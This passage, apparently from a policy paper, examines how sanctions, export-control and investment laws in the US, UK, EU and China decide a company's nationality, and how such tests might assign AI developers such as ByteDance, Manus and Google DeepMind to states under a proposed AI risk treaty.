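American sanctions officials have adopted the kind of fixed percentage that Lord Parker thought a court could not impose. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. A listed person could easily avoid these restrictions by acting through an unlisted company, so OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

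A bank can apply the rule as a short algorithm:

1. Start with the set of persons on the list.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the stakes that members of the set hold in it.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the company in the set.
4. Repeat until a full round adds no new company.

In symbols, company i joins the blocked set when Σⱼ o(j, i) ≥ 0.5, where o(j, i) is the fraction of company i that owner j holds and the sum runs over owners already in the set. A blocked owner's stake counts in full, even if others own part of that owner. If X is blocked and owns half of A, and A owns half of B, then A is blocked and its entire 50 percent stake counts against B. X's economic share of B, meaning the fraction of B's profits that would reach X if every company paid out all its profits, is only half of 50 percent, or 25 percent.

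The table shows this example and three others from OFAC's published guidance. X and Y are on the list, and A, B and C are not.

| Holdings | Company in question | X's economic share of it | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | B | 25% | Yes |
| X and Y each own 25% of A | A | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B, and A and B each own 25% of C | C | 25% | Yes |
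| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own 50% of C | C | 25% | No |

X has the same economic share in every row, but C is not blocked in the last one. There, X's 25 percent is too little to block A or B, so the algorithm counts none of their stakes in C. In the second row, X's and Y's combined stakes are enough to block company A, and OFAC does not require evidence that X and Y know each other.

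Longer chains produce stranger results. If X owns half of company A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C, which owns half of D, then D is blocked even though X's economic share of it is 6.25 percent. If X owns 49 percent of a company that owns all of another, neither company is blocked, even though X's economic share of the second is 49 percent.

This design suits OFAC's purpose. A bank deciding whether it may process a payment can check one link at a time and get a yes or a no, and a company with a blocked owner at 49 percent can find out exactly where it stands. The arithmetic is a poor way to divide responsibility, though. If a treaty assigned risk by benefit, multiplying the stakes along the chain would be more accurate, and X's state would get a quarter of the score in every row of the table.

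OFAC's rule also depends only on ownership. If a blocked person runs a company but owns less than half of it, the rule does not block the company automatically. OFAC can still add the company to the list by name, so it warns Americans to be careful with such companies.

### Does Vladimir Putin control every company in Russia?

The European Union and the United Kingdom add a control test. EU guidance covers, for example, the power to appoint most of a company's board, or to exercise a dominant influence over it under a contract. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) sets out the British version. A sanctioned person owns or controls a company in any of these situations:

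- They hold more than 50 percent of its shares or votes.
- They can appoint or remove most of its board.
- It is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose to, get the company's affairs run as they wish in most cases or in significant respects, "by whatever means".

The British ownership threshold is *more than* 50 percent, while the American and European threshold is 50 percent *or more*. Britain also does not simply add up the stakes of separate sanctioned owners. HM Treasury says it is exploring changing both rules to match those of Britain's partners.

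The wording about what a person could do if they chose to led to an awkward argument in the Court of Appeal case *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023). National Bank Trust, almost entirely owned by Russia's central bank, was one of two Russian banks suing members of the Mints family and others in London. Britain had sanctioned President Putin and Elvira Nabiullina, the central bank's governor. The defendants wanted the case stopped, arguing that Putin and Nabiullina controlled National Bank Trust, so a judgment in its favour would break the sanctions.

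The trial judge had decided that power derived from political office does not count as control. She was concerned that every company in Russia might otherwise be under sanctions. The Court of Appeal rejected her reading in October 2023. In its view, the regulation places no limit on the means of control, covers anyone who "calls the shots", and contains no exception for politicians. The judges acknowledged that Putin, because he stands at the top of a command economy, "could be deemed to control everything in Russia". They added that the government and Parliament could rewrite the regulation if the government disliked that result.

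The Court of Appeal's remarks about control were not binding, because the court had already decided that sanctioned claimants may pursue their cases and obtain judgments in Britain. The defendants therefore lost regardless of who controlled the bank. But the remarks were unanimous, and they worried banks and law firms, which can be penalized for breaking sanctions unknowingly.

The High Court narrowed the idea within weeks, in *Litasco v. Der Mond*. Litasco, the Swiss trading company of the Russian oil group Lukoil, was claiming about €44 million from a Senegalese buyer of Nigerian crude oil. The buyer tried to avoid paying by arguing that a sanctioned person controlled Litasco, either Putin or Lukoil's founder, Vagit Alekperov. But Alekperov held about 8.5 percent of Lukoil and had left Litasco's board after Britain sanctioned him in April 2022.

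The judge was willing to assume that Putin could take over Litasco whenever he wanted. But he thought control meant influence that already exists, not influence that a person could bring about. Otherwise Putin would control companies he had never heard of, whose managers ran them without considering him. The rule at issue prohibited giving money to Putin indirectly, so the relevant control was over how Litasco used the money it received, and there was no evidence that Putin had that control. The judge distinguished *Mints* as a case about a state-owned bank that the parties had accepted Putin controlled.

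In November 2023 the UK government responded with guidance rather than new law, publishing *How 'ownership and control' applies to public officials under financial sanctions* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *Bank Otkritie v Mints Case and Ownership and Control* quotes its main points. The Foreign Office does not generally consider that sanctioned officials control the public bodies they lead, and it does not want sanctions on an official to stop people from paying ordinary taxes and fees. The government also does not consider that Putin controls the whole Russian economy merely because he is president. The guidance shows companies how officials interpret the regulation, but judges can interpret it differently.

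In a 2024 case, *Hellard v. Rossiysky Kredit Bank*, a deputy judge sorted control into four kinds. A person may have a legal right to control the company, or may control it in practice without that right. A person may also have the legal means to acquire control later, or may show no sign of exercising control although there is good reason to think they could. Companies find the last two kinds, which are hypothetical, the hardest part of the test.

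HM Treasury illustrates it with a founder who gives all his shares to three associates and resigns as director after he is sanctioned. The associates run the company without consulting him. But an old deed still lets him replace most of the board by written notice, so he has control even if he never uses the deed. This example is unusually easy because a right to replace most of the board seems to satisfy the second item in the British test, without any speculation about what the founder might do. Real disputes are more likely to involve friends, relatives and favours.

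By mid-2026 the government had not decided on a reform. *Ownership and control*, by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFSI), reports 42 responses to the office's request for evidence. Companies encountered hypothetical control most often in Russian cases and in cases involving trusts, politically connected people and state-linked bodies. They had to pay for outside legal advice and delay business decisions when information was scarce. They disagreed about the remedy, and the existing test still applies during the review.

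A treaty that used a broad control test for AI would run into the *Mints* problem with every state whose government can take over a company at will. If that power amounts to control, every developer located there counts as that state's, whoever owns it, while a developer with the same kind of foreign owner in a country with strong courts might not count as its host state's. This result is unwelcome to sanctions judges, but it is less absurd if the treaty aims to assign risk to whichever state can regulate it, because a government that can seize a laboratory can also inspect it. The drafters could reach the same result more directly by assigning each developer to the state where its laboratory is. A control test adds something only if officials use it in the *Litasco* sense, to find people who already direct the developer.

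### A test that governments can switch off

The United States did not apply a 50 percent rule to its main export-control blacklist, the Entity List, until September 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps this list of foreign companies and people, and suppliers need a licence to provide them with the American technology it specifies. Before the change, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal entity and not itself on the list, so the listed company could keep buying through it.

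The bureau published its Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the rule automatically extends the restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities, individually or together. An unlisted company restricted because of its owners passes the restrictions on to the companies below it in the ownership chain, so the procedure is much like OFAC's.

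Six weeks later the bureau suspended the rule for a year, from 10 November 2025. The White House had announced the suspension as part of a trade truce in which China postponed new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. The bureau expected the pause to save companies 245 licence applications. When it suspended the rule, it also scheduled the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless it acted again.

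The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027 and gives no reason for the extra two months.

In October 2025, American suppliers would have needed a licence under the Affiliates Rule to sell restricted chips to a Chinese AI company that was 60 percent owned by a firm on a US export restriction list. By December, that ownership no longer triggered a licence requirement, even though it had not changed, because the United States had suspended the rule in a deal over minerals.

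A national government may want that flexibility, but it would damage a risk metric. If an AI treaty relied on national ownership rules to decide which state each developer belongs to, a party could change its own risk total, or a rival's, by suspending a regulation. Other parties might suspect that it had done so as a favour, and could not easily rule this out. The treaty itself would therefore have to set the threshold, and all or most of the parties would have to agree to any change.

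### Typical AI companies

Sanctions officials can use a test that gives no answer for most companies, because they take no action against a company unless a listed person owns or controls it. If two listed people do, either one is enough. A proportional AI treaty has no such default, so it matters when a test assigns a company to no state or to more than one.

Suppose the drafters adapt OFAC's algorithm to nationality by running it once for each state, starting with that state's nationals instead of a sanctions list. It then assigns a developer to every state whose nationals, together with the companies they own under the rule, own at least 50 percent of that developer.

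**Dispersed shareholders.** If nationals of state A hold 40 percent of a listed developer, nationals of B hold 25 percent, nationals of C hold 20 percent, and the rest of the shares are scattered, a 50 percent threshold assigns the developer to no state. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent, the figure in the American law aimed at TikTok, would assign it to A, B and C. Even the 40 percent is uncertain, because much of it may belong to investment funds based in A that hold the shares for savers in other countries. Near any threshold, a day's trading could also change the developer's nationality, a worse form of the instability that concerned the International Court of Justice in *Barcelona Traction*.

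When a company from state A and a company from state B each own half of a laboratory, the wording of the ownership threshold decides how its risk is counted. The threshold in American sanctions law, "50 percent or more", would count the laboratory's risk in full for both states. The British threshold, "more than 50 percent", would count it for neither. A control test doesn't settle the matter either, since each partner can block the other's plans but cannot impose its own.

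Shares with extra votes can give a founder control without majority ownership. For example, if a developer's founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and investors hold 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent, but only a tenth of the shares. The adapted OFAC algorithm leaves the founder out because it counts only ownership. Under the British test, which also counts votes, the founder has control. If a single fund in another state owned all 90 ordinary shares, both the fund and the founder would meet the British test.

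When one person controls a company, the treaty also has to say which state that person belongs to. Lord Parker relied on where people lived and what they did, regardless of their citizenship. Many AI founders live outside the country where they were born, and some have more than one passport, as Neuss did. Citizenship is easier to check, but residence is more useful for supervision, as it is with officers at a headquarters.

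**Contractual control in China.** Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in parts of the internet industry, so many Chinese technology groups control companies there through contracts instead of shares. Foreign investors buy shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands. The parent's subsidiary in China signs contracts with a separate Chinese company, known as a variable interest entity, that holds the licences. Chinese citizens, often the founders, legally own the licensed company, but the contracts pass its profits to the group and let the group direct it.

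Suppose that American funds own 60 percent of the Cayman parent's shares and the Chinese founder has most of its votes. The licensed company is Chinese if nationality depends on who owns its own shares. If one follows the contracts to the parent, the company is American by shares but Chinese by votes. Under the British test, control through the contracts would count, because the Court of Appeal in *Mints* read the test as covering a person who controls, possibly through a contract, how somebody else uses their rights. But the contracts may be weaker than shares. If a Chinese court refused to enforce them, its Chinese shareholders would keep the licensed company and the foreign investors would have a claim against a Cayman shell.

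**Nonprofit control.** OpenAI announced in October 2025 that a nonprofit foundation would hold about 26 percent of its reorganised business and appoint its board, while Microsoft would hold about 27 percent. Officials looking for a majority owner would therefore find none, but they could treat the foundation as the controller because it appoints the board. Since nobody owns shares in a foundation, they would then have to rely on where it is registered or where its directors meet. For OpenAI, both point to the United States, but another developer could choose a foundation in any country with convenient rules.

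**Large minority stakes.** A cloud company from state A owns 30 percent of a developer and rents it most of its computing power. State D's sovereign wealth fund owns another 15 percent. Neither stake counts under a 50 percent rule unless other investors from the same state bring the total to the threshold. Yet the cloud company could slow or stop a training run, and either investor might have the right to buy more shares later or to veto a sale of the developer. The right to buy more shares resembles the legal means of acquiring control that the judge described in *Hellard*. British companies have found it very hard to decide whether such a right should count before it is used when the owner is under sanctions.

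The *Litasco* judge asked what the control was over, and the same question would help here. For AI risk, the relevant decisions are probably whether to start or stop a large training run, whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply. An investor may have a say over dividends and mergers but not over these decisions. The cloud company can end a run by withdrawing its machines, but it can't order the developer to begin one, and the developer may be able to rent machines elsewhere. The drafters would have to decide whether this kind of veto counts as control. If it does, a single developer could have controllers in three or four states. Those states could all share a duty to prevent a dangerous run, but a metric that assigns each developer to one state would need a rule for choosing among them.

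## Which nationality tests have governments applied to AI companies?

Governments usually decide whether an AI company is Chinese or American for a narrow purpose, such as keeping chips from a rival country or blocking the sale of a start-up. They combine registration, headquarters, ownership and control to suit that purpose, so a company can be Chinese under one test and not under another.

### Renting chips across a border

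Until November 2026, American export controls covered shipments of AI chips but mostly not their remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence.

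The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended much of that freedom on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

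Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's laboratory at the end of 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, and data centres that already had such customers received 90 days to obtain a licence.

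The rule depends on the customer's nationality, regardless of where the machines are or who owns them. In the example of Summit, Bridge and Lab, suppose Lab rents machines in state D. American officials would check Lab's headquarters in state C and Summit's in state A, and could ignore both D and Bridge. Either headquarters is enough to trigger the rule. A Shanghai subsidiary of an American group is covered because of its own headquarters, and a Californian subsidiary of a Chinese group because of its parent's. This makes sense for a government that wants to miss as few Chinese users as possible, but in a risk metric it could count the same developer in full for two states.

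The licence requirement depends on how the chips will be used as well as on nationality, because the bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent a thousand H100s abroad to select videos, but a supplier needs a licence if the company will use them to train a large model. Data centres must also check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. These checks seem to treat ownership as evidence, since the requirement itself refers only to headquarters.

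Another provision of the same regulation favours American groups. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. They do not need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that they file certain reports. A supplier can therefore ship chips to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but needs one for a Malaysian-owned centre next door. The American-owned centre cannot use this exclusion to serve large Chinese customers, because the remote-access requirement still applies.

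### What counts as a headquarters?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the bureau has applied this test to shipments since 17 November 2023. The bureau issued the guidance in May 2026, after companies asked whether it still enforced the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries, and confirmed that it did. In January of that year, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) had added a requirement that licence applicants list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

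In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked the bureau whether it intended to determine where a company is "headquartered" by a simple test, such as the place of incorporation, or by a subjective test that weighs several ties. Both the May 2026 guidance and the summary of the November rule use the word without defining it.

The meaning of "headquartered" matters for ByteDance, whose ultimate parent is a Cayman Islands company. If it meant "incorporated", a ByteDance subsidiary based in Singapore could rent an unlimited number of chips, although one based in Beijing could not. The bureau is very unlikely to want that result, because many other Chinese technology groups also have Cayman parents. If the word refers to a mixture of ties, officials can count ByteDance as Chinese, but a data centre operator in Malaysia has to predict their decision for every customer with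 a complicated structure.

Export controls can work with such a vague word because an unsure supplier can apply for a licence or turn the customer away, and the consequences of its caution fall on the two companies. If a state's treaty duties depended on the same word, the state would have a strong incentive to argue for the meaning that gave it the smaller total.

### A law written for one company

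Congress used a much broader set of ties in the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. The law's definition of a company "controlled by a foreign adversary" covers four kinds of tie to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea:

- The company was formed under that country's law.
- It has its headquarters, principal place of business or domicile there.
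- Persons with one of those ties own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of such persons.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough. According to Milhaupt and colleagues, global investment firms own about 60 percent of ByteDance, employees own about 20 percent, and the co-founder Zhang Yiming, a Chinese citizen, owns the remaining 20 percent. Zhang's shares carry extra votes that give him a majority. TikTok has never operated in mainland China, and its executives work in Singapore and Los Angeles.

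A 50 percent ownership rule would probably not make ByteDance Chinese, because Chinese holdings would come to only about 40 percent even if every employee shareholder were Chinese. A test based on voting power would make it Chinese if control by a private Chinese citizen is enough. The law's 20 percent threshold is also hard to apply, since Zhang's stake is almost exactly that size and the definition depends on where an owner is domiciled, not on citizenship. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law, so nobody had to apply the definition to them.

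The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It emphasised that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the government's intelligence work and gives the government power over private data that the company holds. By this reasoning, the foreign government's power over the company matters more than where the company is registered or the size of anyone's stake.

The law required the sale not only to transfer shares but also to end any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. President Trump delayed enforcement through five executive orders while American and Chinese officials negotiated, and decided in September 2025 that the planned deal met the law's conditions. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture for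 TikTok's American business. Other investors took smaller stakes, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

Companies can structure their ownership to stay just below a published threshold. ByteDance's stake in the joint venture is just under the law's 20 percent limit, yet ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Its subsidiaries also still manage advertising and online sales in the United States. As of May 2026, two shareholders in rival companies were asking a federal court to decide whether these links break the law's ban on operational relationships. If an AI treaty set a 20 percent threshold, an investor could stop at 19.9 percent and keep its influence through a licence for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a contract for computing power.

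The Chinese government also had power over the deal, because in August 2020 it had added this kind of recommendation technology to the list of technologies that companies may not export without approval. The investors had to satisfy both Washington, which could close the American market to TikTok, and Beijing, which could forbid the transfer of the algorithm.

### A developer's own nationality test

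AI companies also apply nationality tests to their customers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies controlled from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic said it was concerned that governments there could force companies to share data or help intelligence services, a concern similar to the Supreme Court's reasoning about ByteDance.

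Anthropic can choose any threshold because it only has to decide whom to sell to. That freedom matters for a hypothetical developer registered in the Cayman Islands. Its managers work in Singapore, but its engineers built its first models in Beijing. A founder who lives in Beijing owns 30 percent of the shares and American funds own the other 70 percent, with one vote per share.

| Test | Deciding fact | Result |
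|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule, if a headquarters is where managers work | Managers in Singapore | Not Chinese |
| Definition of control in the TikTok law | 30 percent held from Beijing | Under Chinese control |
| Anthropic's ownership threshold | Less than half held from China | Not barred by ownership |
| Majority ownership | 70 percent held by American funds | American |
| Origin test | First models built in Beijing | Chinese |

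The differences between these tests do little harm while each test is used only for its own purpose. A legislator who fears foreign influence on public opinion may reasonably accept a low threshold, and a seller that wants to keep legitimate customers may prefer a high one. In a risk metric, however, these differences would determine which country is assigned a company's risk.

### Manus moves to Singapore

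The origin test in the table comes mostly from the case of Manus, an AI agent, or program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching and writing up a subject. A Chinese start-up developed it in China and released it in March 2025. It quickly attracted attention abroad, and later that year the company moved its headquarters and staff to Singapore. Meta bought the company for about $2 billion around the start of 2026.

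By then Manus had few of the ties that make a company Chinese under the classical tests. Its managers were in Singapore and its new ultimate parent was in California. Nevertheless, China's Ministry of Commerce opened a review in January 2026 into whether the sale had broken Chinese controls on technology exports. According to Milhaupt and colleagues, the ministry holds that Chinese laws on technology transfer apply wherever a company is legally based. The authorities summoned Manus's founders and barred them from leaving China during the review.

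On 27 April 2026 a different body, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to withdraw from the transaction, which Meta had already completed. The purchase has since been reversed, and Manus is an independent company again.

The order's legal basis is less clear than its effect. The review began with export controls, which cover technology leaving China. Milhaupt and colleagues say the final order was issued under China's 2020 measures for the security review of foreign investment, and that it was the first prohibition under them. Those measures cover foreign investment in China, so applying them to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one requires some remaining link to China. That link could be a Chinese subsidiary, the technology or the people, and each would set a different precedent for treaty drafters.

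### Three readings of the Manus order

Some of the evidence fits an origin test, under which technology first developed in China remains subject to Chinese control after the company leaves. The ministry's position comes close to this, and China had already used its export list to gain a say in the sale of TikTok. But if the export of technology was the problem, it is odd that the review began only after Meta's purchase, because the acquired company had moved its staff and headquarters months earlier, presumably along with much of its technology.

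An origin test is also difficult to apply to AI products that combine work from several countries. Ji Yichao, a founder of the AI agent Manus, said soon after its release that it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent software came from China, but some of the product's capability came from the United States. Officials would have to divide Manus between the two countries if they traced each component to its origin, but would credit China with Claude's contribution if they looked only at the finished product.

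The travel ban suggests a people test instead, in which a company remains Chinese because its founders are Chinese citizens whom the government can reach. The ban probably made the order much easier to enforce, since Meta's headquarters are beyond the commission's reach. China has also limited travel by other AI staff. For Shein, however, the founder's citizenship has mattered less than the company's remaining ties to China. He became a citizen of Singapore, which does not allow dual nationality, so the controller's nationality changed without any sale of shares. Yet early in 2026 he publicly affirmed the company's Chinese roots before provincial Communist Party leaders. Shein still depends on Chinese factories and has been waiting for Beijing's approval to list its shares in Hong Kong.

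Alternatively, the order may have been a decision about a single deal. Foreign investment review normally works case by case, and the Chinese authorities had gone more than five years without issuing a prohibition under the 2020 measures. Other companies with Chinese roots have moved to Singapore without facing a similar order. The buyer was also one of the largest American AI companies. According to a *Financial Times* report that Milhaupt and colleagues cite, officials feared "selling young crops", which presumably means losing promising start-ups before they mature.

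The single-deal reading seems the safest legally, because China has published no general rule that every AI company founded there stays Chinese. Founders may still act as if there were one. A start-up planning to move from Beijing to Singapore now has to consider that a later sale could fail, and so does an American buyer. Milhaupt and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion, that a company with deep roots in China can change its legal identity by moving without ending China's regulatory claims on it.

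These tests would have assigned Manus's score in a risk metric to different states within little more than a year. The headquarters test would have moved the score from China to Singapore in 2025. An ultimate-parent rule would have moved it to the United States when Meta bought the company, and out again when the deal was undone. An origin test would have kept it with China throughout, even while Meta's managers could give Manus orders.

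### Four sides of a company's identity

Milhaupt and colleagues try to explain why the classical tests no longer settle such cases by dividing a company's national identity into four facets. The legal facet consists of the classical tests. The economic facet is where the company has its sales, suppliers, workers and data. The political facet includes what governments fear or want from the company. The symbolic facet is the nationality the public attributes to it.

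ByteDance's apparent nationality depends on the measure used. Legally, it is a Cayman company. Economically, it gets about 80 percent of its revenue from China, although TikTok earns most of its own revenue in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Politically, Congress declared it to be controlled by a foreign adversary. Symbolically, most American adults in a 2024 poll believed that the Chinese government used TikTok to influence public opinion.

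The facets of a company's nationality can also conflict without causing much dispute. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is legally Taiwanese, and the Taiwanese public sees it that way. But foreigners own about 70 percent of its shares and hold six of its ten board seats. Under a majority-ownership rule, it might count as foreign, or have no clear nationality if its foreign owners come from many countries. Taiwan's government nevertheless decides whether TSMC may enter joint ventures abroad.

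The paper identifies two newer tests. Under one, the "data seat" test, a company's nationality depends on where its data is and who can access it. Access seems to matter more than location. TikTok had been routing American users' data to Oracle's servers in the United States since 2022, but the American government was not persuaded because engineers or officials in China might still have been able to reach the data.

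The other new test is government influence, a state's power to direct a private company without owning much of it. A Chinese state fund holds only 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, but the stake comes with a board seat for an official and influence over content on Douyin, the mainland Chinese version of TikTok. Another ByteDance company in China has an internal Communist Party committee. Milhaupt and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know exactly what such committees do, and that it is uncertain whether the stake or the committee gives the state real influence over TikTok abroad.

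Western governments use similar powers. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the American government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto important decisions and make board appointments. Italy stripped a Chinese state-owned company of its governance rights in the tyre maker Pirelli, although the Chinese company remained the largest shareholder. Control passed to an Italian shareholder without any sale of shares, and an ownership test would detect neither this change nor the American government's new powers over U.S. Steel.

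### Could rival states accept the same test?

The two new tests reflect who actually controls a company better than a share register does, but they would be difficult to turn into values of w. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of TikTok's user data is probably a model's weights. A data-seat test could assign the developer to the state where the weights are, or to the state whose people can reach them. The developer can copy weights to another country far faster than it can move a laboratory, and it may keep copies in several countries at once. To find out who has access, inspectors would have to examine security systems that both the company and its government want to keep secret. The United States and China are unlikely to open their leading laboratories to each other just to make the denominator of a cost-sharing formula more accurate.

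A government-influence test is even harder to agree on because the result depends on its wording. If the drafters list party committees and China's intelligence law, China will refuse. China could propose listing golden shares and court orders for data held abroad instead, and the United States would object. A neutral test might cover any government that can legally order a developer to stop training or hand over its models. But that would raise the *Mints* problem again, since almost every government has some such power over companies on its territory. The test would therefore work better for assigning overlapping duties to states than for dividing a budget among them.

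A test could instead combine many ties into a single judgement, as the publisher of the S&P 500 share index does. It includes only American companies, which it identifies by registration, headquarters and main stock exchange. It disregards the registration if the company seems to have chosen it for convenience. When the remaining evidence conflicts, a committee weighs other factors, including where the assets and employees are and what investors think. Accenture, registered in Ireland, and Carnival, registered in Panama, can therefore count as American. Investors accept the result because the publisher owns the index, and those who disagree can use another. Nobody owns a treaty in this way, and two rival states would probably fight over the seats on the committee.

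European insolvency law offers a more useful precedent for limiting which evidence counts. When a company fails, courts must find the centre of its main interests, which they presume to be its registered office. The European Court of Justice held in 2006 that only facts "both objective and ascertainable by third parties" can overturn this presumption. An AI treaty could adopt the same restriction and count laboratories, published addresses and large data centres, but not suspicions about private instructions. Rivals could check such facts without trusting each other. However, the test would miss a government that secretly directs a developer, which is what the United States fears most in ByteDance's case.

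A treaty could also hold governments to claims they have already made. If China forbids the sale of a developer because its technology is Chinese, the developer could count towards China's total for as long as China keeps that power over it. A company could count towards the American total if the United States exempts it from a licence because its ultimate parent is American. Each government would find it awkward to deny its own published decision, and governments would not need to agree on a theory of corporate nationality.

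This would not cover every developer, because some attract no claims and others, like TikTok, attract two. It would also change what governments do. China's claim on Manus stopped Meta from acquiring a promising company. If the claim had also increased China's treaty duties, officials might have let the sale go ahead, or stopped it by privately pressuring the founders instead of issuing an order. The same goes for the American exclusion, which currently brings business to American groups without any diplomatic drawback. Past claims are therefore weak evidence of what either state would accept once a claim carried treaty duties.

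Discretion is another obstacle, as it was with the Affiliates Rule. The President decided whether TikTok's sale met the law while his officials were negotiating trade with China. Of the ties in these cases, the locations of laboratories and top managers would be the hardest to change during such a negotiation, because both sides can observe them and moving them takes time.

Nearly all of these measures grew out of rivalry between the United States and China. Governments mostly wanted to know whether a company was tied to the rival country, and they had little reason to decide how much of a developer belongs to each of two friendly states.

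## Which country should count Google DeepMind's models?

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has close ties to both the United Kingdom and the United States. The two countries are allies, so neither has had to decide in a sanctions case or a blocked sale whether the laboratory is British or American. Officials calculating a risk metric would have to start from company filings.

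### One laboratory, several companies

The founders incorporated DeepMind Technologies Limited in Britain on 23 September 2010, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, and Google bought it in 2014. Companies House records show that on 24 January 2014 the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman stopped being company secretary and Kenneth Yi, an American lawyer whose address is Google's California headquarters, became a director.

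In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its own AI research team, and named the result Google DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". "Google DeepMind" is therefore the name of a laboratory that spans several companies, including the British company DeepMind Technologies.

DeepMind Technologies has a single share, which belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings. Google LLC is further up the ownership chain, and the ultimate parent is Alphabet Inc., which is registered in Delaware and headquartered in Mountain View, California.

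The British company sells research to the rest of the group at prices that include a profit margin, and in 2024 it charged £1,325 million. It has no employees, because other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce and bill it for their time. Its only tangible assets were furniture and fittings worth £176,000. One of its two directors, Yi, lives in the United States, and the other apparently lives in Ireland.

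A treaty could copy the International Law Commission's exception for empty registrations and measure a company's business by its own employees, equipment and resident directors. Officials who applied that test mechanically to these facts would mistake part of one of the world's leading AI laboratories for an empty shell.

Bills between Alphabet companies are a poor guide too. DeepMind's turnover fell by 13 percent between 2023 and 2024 because other Alphabet companies charged it much less for everything except staff. Its staff costs rose by 22 percent over the same period. If Britain's share of the risk score depended on DeepMind's turnover, that share could have fallen in a year when the group spent more on DeepMind's research staff.

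Even the British government has dealt with the laboratory through an American company. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is an agreement with Google LLC of Mountain View, which the text calls "Google DeepMind". Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive, signed it. If a treaty assigned the laboratory to the country where its developer is registered, the result would depend on whether the drafters named DeepMind Technologies or Google LLC as the developer.

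### Where the people and machines are

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and had about 6,000 staff in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*, which does not divide them by country. Google's main British company had 7,029 employees in 2024, according to City AM's *Google DeepMind* page, but many of them presumably sell advertising or work on other products. These numbers are consistent with either a majority or a minority of the laboratory's researchers working in London.

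DeepMind reports in its accounts that the British company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the company's entire energy supply, including electricity and heating for its offices, would run only about 470 to 650 chips, so it can't be training Gemini on machines it operates itself.

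The machines therefore almost certainly belong to other companies in the group, which could have put them in several countries. The United States is the best guess because Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But a national count is weak evidence about any one training run, and Google does not normally say which data centres it used to train a model.

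### Who controls Alphabet?

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each. In April 2026 Page had 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin had 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they had 52.7 percent, although these shares made up only about 6 percent of all the shares in the company. (The founders may also own non-voting shares, which the voting table leaves out.)

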